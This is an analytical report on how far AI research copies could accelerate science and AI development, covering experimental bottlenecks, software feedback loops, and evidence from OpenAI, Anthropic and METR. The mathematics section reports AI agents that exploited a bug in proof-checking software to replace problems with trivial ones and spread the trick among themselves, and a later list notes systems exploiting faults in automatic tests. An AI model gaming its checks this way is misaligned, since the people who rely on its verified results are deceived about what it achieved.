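The exponent is only a rough guide. Spending on labour includes the wages of technicians who do physical work, but copies could take over some tasks that research organisations now count as non-labour costs. If the exponent for thinking were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the laboratory's gain would be about 4-fold.

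MacAskill and Moorhouse also apply the adjustment to their claim about a century of progress in a decade. To allow for physical limits, they raise their estimate of the growth in cognitive effort this would require from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Solving their equation with P fixed and continuous growth gives about 80,000-fold, which is still far below the 10-million-fold growth in their conservative scenario. That scenario would still produce about 170 years of ordinary progress, compared with 280 if physical inputs kept pace. Their claim still holds after this correction if enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments.

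### How easily thinking replaces experiments

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With physical and cognitive inputs measured relative to their present levels, a more general version of the formula is

S = (0.7 × C^r + 0.3 × P^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

As σ approaches 1, this formula becomes the one MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Above 1, the inputs replace each other more easily. Below 1, they are complements, like lorries and drivers, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions.

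The table keeps P at its present level and λ at 0.75, and shows the initial rate of progress.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rate with 44 times the thinking | Rate with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 12 times | No limit |
| 1 | 7 times | No limit |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 37 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

Moving from 1 to 0.8 makes a modest difference for the laboratory but a very large one for forecasts in which cognitive effort grows millions of times over, because any value below 1 caps how fast the field can progress. At 0.5, no number of copies could make the field progress even three times as fast until somebody built more equipment or ran more experiments.

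The right value varies between fields, because they wait for different things.

| Field | What research often waits for | How more thinking could help | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Computing power for experiments | Learning more from small experiments | Very large training runs |
| Mathematics | Checking | Writing proofs that a computer can check | People understanding the results |
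| Software | Review and adoption | Automatic testing and review | Users learning and choosing new programs |
| Medicine | Trials | Choosing better treatments to test | The body's response to treatment |

### Computing power in machine learning

AI research has physical limits even though its experiments run on computers. Testing a new training method means training models with it, and copies can't make the chips run faster by thinking harder. If the field's computing power for experiments stays the same while its research effort grows 44-fold, each work-year of research has one forty-fourth as much computing power.

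Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and computing power replace each other. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it. This suggests that computing and researchers are substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

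Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computation. As models get larger, an experiment close to the size of the best models needs more computing power. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that experiments and researchers are complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

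In the table above, one of these estimates gives progress 12 times as fast and the other gives no acceleration. The data aren't enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is based on better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the result.

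Better experimental design is one way around the limit on computing power. If tests on a model a thousandth of the size reliably predict how the full-sized model will behave, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to extrapolate from small models as fixed. A large increase in careful thinking might improve it, but an effect that appears only in the largest models would still need a large test.

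Later work discusses the problem but does not resolve it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes four shortages: computing power for experiments, computing power to run AI researchers, computing power to train new models, and human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour, but its model omits limits on experiments and training.

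A laboratory with a fixed number of chips also has to divide them between running copies and running experiments. If copies do all the thinking and σ is 1, the exponents imply that 70% of the chips should run copies and 30% should run experiments. If σ is below 1, the share for experiments should grow as each copy needs less computing power, because thinking is then no longer the scarce input. An estimate that assumes every chip runs copies leaves no computing power for testing their ideas.

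### Checking in mathematics

Mathematics has the fewest physical limits of the four fields, and a recent release shows what can happen when thinking requires fewer resources. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription.

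That average doesn't cover the whole release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that some of the best-known results, including one about the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure.

Problems with checking emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

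Computers can do part of the checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Roughly 216 did not. If an expert needed two weeks to check each of these, an illustrative figure that would be quick for a major result, checking them all would take more than eight work-years.

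Converting a proof into Lean can take less time than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's own figures for another result, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The model took about 88 hours to find it and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

But a Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or important, or that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. The checking software can also have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and others in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the method.

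Understanding a proof can take longer still. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer tried to read a manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague said it was so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes similar difficulties in the first round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems. Together the models solved about eight problems, but they also produced thousands of pages of worthless mathematics. Some mistakes were deep inside long calculations, where readers could easily miss them.

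How much this slows innovation depends on who has to use the results. Copies could build on one another's computer-checked theorems without waiting for people to understand them, so the number of proved theorems might grow very quickly. But people would still have to understand a theorem to apply it in physics or engineering, or to decide which questions to pursue next. The October release shows that an AI system can produce candidate results faster than mathematicians can check them, but it doesn't yet show how many of them are correct, new and useful.

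### Review and adoption in software

Software developers have used AI long enough for researchers to compare how much they produce with the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, slightly more than double.

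Not all of that rise was due to AI, and the size of AI's effect is much less certain than its direction. In their main estimate, He and colleagues compared developers with co-workers in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI use. Two other methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools for longer.

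The number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. People reviewed more pull requests, but the company made up most of the difference by moving review to AI systems. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

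Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues couldn't measure hidden defects or how hard the code would be to maintain, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the new code. Because the company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, the researchers consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than a typical result.

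In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of turning code into a finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code autocompletion to agents that work alone.

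| Measure | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 30% |

Much of the extra activity therefore didn't lead to more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. In their model, the results imply a σ of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. They also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had generally increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not.

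Usage may have stayed flat because many of the additional apps are poor, or because good ones take time to attract users. The study doesn't measure quality directly, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Releases could also contain more improvements than before, in which case 30% more releases could mean more than 30% more useful software.

Neither study gives a value of σ for the laboratory, because today's developers use AI for some stages and do others themselves. In the main example, copies are as able as human researchers, so they could also review code, plan a release and fix its faults, which should narrow the gap between activity and results. But an organisation may still require a person to approve important changes, and users would still have limited time to try new programs.

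### Trials in medicine

More thinking cannot shorten the wait in a drug trial to see whether patients get better. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test and approve. If design goes 44 times as fast, it takes about 17 days, but the whole process still takes just over eight years instead of ten, which is only about 1.24 times as fast.

Drug developers can still produce more successful drugs without shortening any trial. If better design raises the share of drug candidates that succeed in trials from 10% to 30%, the same number of trials yields three times as many drugs. Estimates of progress in medicine should therefore separate how soon the first results arrive from how many drugs succeed each year afterwards.

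Some delays come from rules rather than biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. A key meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration took place almost a month after Pfizer announced its main trial results. The agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which may explain part of the delay. Faster thinking by researchers wouldn't by itself shorten the notice period, though a government could.

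Simulation might replace some laboratory work, for example in predicting how a drug moves through the body. The best evidence that computation can reduce the need for experiments is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken about 80 years to produce as many structures as AlphaFold did in one. But they note that its predictions leave out details that matter for how drugs work. AlphaFold also depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Simulating a whole patient would be far harder, because the simulation couldn't reveal a side effect if nobody had included its cause.

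### How quickly institutions and users can change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will change society gradually, over decades. A new method has to become a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Organisations also adopt it cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI's effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

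He and colleagues point out that between the 1970s and the 1990s, investment in computers raised productivity only when companies also reorganised work and trained people in new skills. At the company they studied, output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as developers used the tools more. Even so, the company approached its target in ten months rather than decades. The gain was much smaller in older code, which suggests that established organisations may move more slowly than new ones.

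Slow adoption delays the benefits of an invention more than it delays the invention itself. Copies working in a laboratory could start using a new research method as soon as they read about it, even if hospitals and factories took years to adopt the resulting products. But users find faults and needs that designers missed, so slow adoption would also slow innovation, though less for a theorem than for a medical device.

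Genewein and colleagues list several other frictions, though they consider the size of each an open question:

- New ideas about the physical world have to pass tests that take time. Chemical reactions have their own speeds, heavy objects take time to move, and nobody can simulate new organisms or complex weather precisely over long periods.
- Tests of quality may not keep up with the work. Once AI systems exceed human ability, people may no longer be able to judge their results fast enough, and systems may learn to exploit faults in automatic tests.
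- Further growth in computing needs money, energy, chips and raw materials.
- Governments may deliberately slow AI development after accidents or public opposition, although economic and military competition pushes the other way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if thinking were abundant and experiments scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results in detail. Researchers could also return to old data that nobody had time to study thoroughly. There would be strong incentives to build more laboratories, first with people doing the physical work under AI direction and later with robots.

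They also argue that the slowest field doesn't set the pace for all the others. Medicine and particle physics could stand still while mathematics, computing and simulation advanced quickly enough to bring a century of progress in total. They concede that total productivity isn't a simple average of progress in separate fields, because a field can become a smaller part of the economy as its products get cheaper. Patients waiting for a clinical trial to finish would also not benefit from faster progress in mathematics.

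These replies give good reasons to doubt that experiments will stay as they are, but they don't show that σ is 1 or higher. Better experimental design gets more from each experiment, while new laboratories increase P. If σ is below 1, both would raise the ceiling in the table without removing it. An estimate for a particular field should therefore include how quickly its physical capacity can grow. Adding capacity might take days in software, but building a new particle accelerator takes many years.

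### Counting the same delay twice

An estimate can easily count the same delay more than once. Suppose a tenth of the field's work consists of waiting for experiments. Under Amdahl's law, the formula for work that has to happen in sequence, 44 times the effort then makes the work only 8.3 times as fast. Putting that 8.3 into the equation with P fixed makes progress appear only 3 times as fast instead of 7. But fixing P already accounts for the shortage of experiments, so the wait is counted twice.

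The logarithmic equation credited to Phil Trammell causes a similar problem. It already accounts for researchers waiting for experiments, so using it with a fixed P would count the same delay twice. The earlier deductions for waiting copies can also overlap with a fixed P. If the laboratory's 44-fold advantage has already fallen to 22-fold because copies stand idle until experiments finish, P should not reduce it again for that reason.

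Amdahl's law is best for estimating when a single project will finish, and the idea production function is best for estimating how fast a whole field moves. A separate deduction is reasonable for anything that neither P nor λ covers, such as a regulator's fixed notice period.

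## When digital researchers improve digital researchers

Suppose the laboratory's field is AI software, and its copies find a way to run their own model with half the computation. The same chips can then run 200,000 copies instead of 100,000, and the larger group starts looking for the next improvement. This is a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software, which produces more or better AI researchers on the same hardware.

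An improvement can make copies cheaper to run, faster or more capable. Cheaper or faster copies can start work as soon as the laboratory installs the new software. More capable copies usually need a new training run, which may take months, although better training methods can shorten it.

### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good described the basic argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

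Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned a related idea into equations. He expected the first very intelligent machine to be expensive to train and the next one cheap, because the contents of its memory could be copied across. Within about ten years of the first human-level machine, he thought, people could build 10,000 of them, enough to match all the world's computer scientists. His model has two parts:

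1. The research community grows each year by R × x, where R is spending on machines and x is how much computing power a dollar buys.
2. x grows at a proportional rate of 0.173 × c a year, where c is the size of the community, including humans and machines.

Both c and x start at 1. If c stayed at 1, computing power per dollar would double every four years, as it did when Solomonoff was writing. But as c grows, machines get cheaper faster, and the same spending adds more of them. If each year's spending at first buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, this takes about four and a half years.

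Solomonoff recognised that an infinite answer means the equations have broken down, but he still thought hundredfold growth within the 11 years was very likely. His equations don't account for "fishing out", the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. They also depend on buying more hardware, so they don't show what better software could do alone.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, two ideas that people often combine. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI systems designs a more intelligent successor. In a speed explosion, AI systems design faster processors and then run on them. If speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months, so all the later doublings would fit within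 four years of the start. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers adds in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion" of AI researchers.

An intelligence explosion need not be sudden. Chalmers's argument requires only that intelligence far beyond the human level emerge within decades of AI that is more intelligent than every human.

### When progress speeds up on fixed hardware

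Better software lets the laboratory do more research on the same chips, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Progress accelerates on fixed hardware if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the amount of research those chips can do in a given time.

The table compares a case in which each doubling of cumulative input triples performance with one in which it raises performance by 50%. Both cases assume that copies do all the research, the first doubling takes 12 months, and each improvement takes effect at the end of its stage.

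| Stage | Research needed | Performance if each stage triples it | Months needed | Performance if each stage adds half | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 5.3 | 2.25 | 21 |
| 4 | 8 | 27 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 28 |

In the first case, software performance rises 81-fold in 29 months. In the second, it rises about fivefold in six and a half years, and each stage takes longer than the last. If each doubling of input exactly doubled performance, every stage would take 12 months.

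If the first case continued forever, infinitely many stages would fit into three years. Real systems run into limits long before that. Genewein and colleagues expect growth of this kind to bend into an S-shaped curve, but they consider the timing for AI research unknown.

Researchers usually express the return to software research as the number of times performance doubles when cumulative input doubles once. The return is about 1.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. In the idea production function, this return corresponds to λ divided by β. For the whole economy, λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, which gives a return of only 0.31, but software may be very different.

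### Estimates of the return

Researchers estimate the return by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to do this and estimates a return of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Related estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1, but with wide margins of error.

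*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, for the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research doubles. At the median, doubling cumulative research makes software 2.3 times as good. The paper gives about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

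MacAskill and Moorhouse call the odds of an accelerating software loop roughly even, because many estimates are close to the threshold, some above it and some below.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and others, shows how much the estimated return depends on the data. It uses an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to train a model of given ability to a third each year. Research inputs, such as staff and computing power for experiments, have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The paper lists several other estimates of algorithmic progress. The table applies the same method to them, dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of 3.

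| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

Some of this variation comes from measuring different things. Much of the improvement since 2024 has come from changes made after initial training, so the first three rows probably miss part of it. The estimate of research inputs is also weak. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, every return in the table is too high.

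### Whether the present loop is strong enough

A return above 1 is enough only if copies do all the research, so that doubling the software's performance doubles the research effort. People still do much of the work, and doubling the software's performance less than doubles their productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this weaker loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. In their data, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the loop can sustain acceleration only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

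They then compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with the company's Mythos Preview model. If that gain applied to all research effort, it would average 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48%, roughly half of what the condition requires.

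The paper therefore concludes that the loops are still too weak for progress to keep accelerating by itself, although they seem to be getting stronger. The actual loop is weaker than the calculation implies. The fourfold gain comes from staff members' own estimates, which its authors think are very likely too high. People are only one input to research, so making them four times as productive raises total research effort by less than fourfold.

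However, the conclusion depends on the estimated return. With the tenfold estimate of yearly efficiency gains, the required improvement falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so the observed 9% would be enough. The tenfold estimate may be wrong, but the calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining loop.

Revenue can create another loop, because better models earn more money to pay for the chips and data that help train the next models. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study networks of such loops. Loops too weak to sustain acceleration alone may sustain it together. But buying and installing chips takes longer than changing software, so a loop that depends on new chips would probably be slower than one driven purely by software.

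### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Most figures on how much AI contributes to AI research come from AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led.

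The share of work led by AI doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Claude might lead many small tasks while people make the few decisions that matter most, or people might spend the time they save on work of little value. In the month the 26% figure covers, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it didn't believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to strengthen its security and monitoring before it reaches that point.

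Anthropic then invited METR to examine the claim. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

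METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

Several things could make the 1.9 misleading:

- Different ways of analysing the tests give anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.
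- The index consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check, on which AI may improve faster than on other work.
- Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Diario Popular notes in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

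People disagree about whether Anthropic has now reached its own threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has. Anthropic has promised its own analysis.

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a much higher figure than METR's estimate of progress. The two figures need not conflict. If researchers account for a third of research input, which is about their share of the cost of developing models, and λ is 0.75, making them 12 times as productive would make progress 12^(0.75/3), or about 1.9, times as fast. The close match with METR's figure is partly luck, because the polls describe October 2026 and METR's figure covers the whole year before it.

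Polls like these are also weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) recommended larger samples, different wording and more detailed response options. Employees may count tasks they would never have done without AI, and these can be worth much less than the time they would have taken.

Even if the pace has doubled, it may not keep rising. A better tool can double the speed of research once, while a self-sustaining loop would speed it up again with each generation of models, even if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. METR made a single estimate for the whole period since October 2025, which can't show whether the pace is still rising. But METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

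Anthropic already has data that could help. Its employees' latest estimate of their productivity was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had also doubled, the 15% threshold would require the new model to score no more than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, because with a larger gap each point would have added too little.

Other causes can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason at length before answering. People could have developed that method without much help from AI. METR likewise thinks that other causes mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025.

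### Will harder ideas stop the loop?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in machine intelligence is unlikely to keep accelerating. Good ideas get harder to find, and large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in what computers can do. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady improvement in playing strength.

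Ideas can get much harder to find while the return stays above 1. For transistors on a chip, the β of about 0.2 given earlier implies a return of about 5. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or doubled about four times, while transistors doubled many more times. Estimates of the return already include this growing difficulty, so it shouldn't count against the loop again.

Thorstad's point about computing power matters more when the loop depends on making each copy more able, because doubling efficiency may then add too little ability to keep the loop going. The evidence from chess doesn't affect gains from making copies cheaper, since software that halves the cost of each copy gives the laboratory twice as many for the same money.

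The return can also fall as the best opportunities run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity. Better code can at most double its speed. Similarly, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each take half the computation, even eliminating that process's computation would only double overall efficiency. The result could be a "growth spurt" that ends when the easy improvements run out.

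### Weak tests and scarce experiments

Copies can reliably improve software only if they can tell which changes help. Some improvements are easy to test for, such as a program running faster or a model reaching the same score with less training. It is much harder to tell whether a research question is worth asking or a result is convincing.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this second kind of work in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* They gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the projects rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but both failures were in the judgement that full automation would require.

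AI models' research judgement may be improving. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is again the company's own figure, and choosing the next step in an existing project may be easier than choosing which project to pursue.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore think it more likely that AI progress will first accelerate in narrow areas where results are easy to check. AI systems could quickly get better at optimising code and training while improving slowly at work that is harder to measure. They could still discover something with wider uses, such as a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

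A shortage of computing power for experiments raises the return required for the loop to accelerate. In the earlier formula with fixed physical inputs, doubling the thinking raises research effort by 62% instead of 100%. The loop then accelerates only if the return exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 would be too low.

More efficient software may also reduce the computation that experiments need. If copies halve the computation needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the threshold returns to 1. This helps less if test models must be nearly as large as the largest models to be informative, and the largest models keep growing.

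### Adding feedback to an estimate

Estimates of how many copies will run in future may already include some of this progress. The threefold yearly gain in inference efficiency used earlier includes whatever help AI has already given researchers, so it should be raised only if AI speeds up progress further. If software progress became twice as fast, efficiency would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. With hardware growing 3.4-fold, the number of copies would grow about 31-fold that year instead of tenfold.

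The laboratory's own copies contribute to this growth only if they work on AI software. If all 100,000 work on chemistry, they may produce better materials or medicines, but they will depend on other researchers to make the next copies cheaper, faster or more capable.
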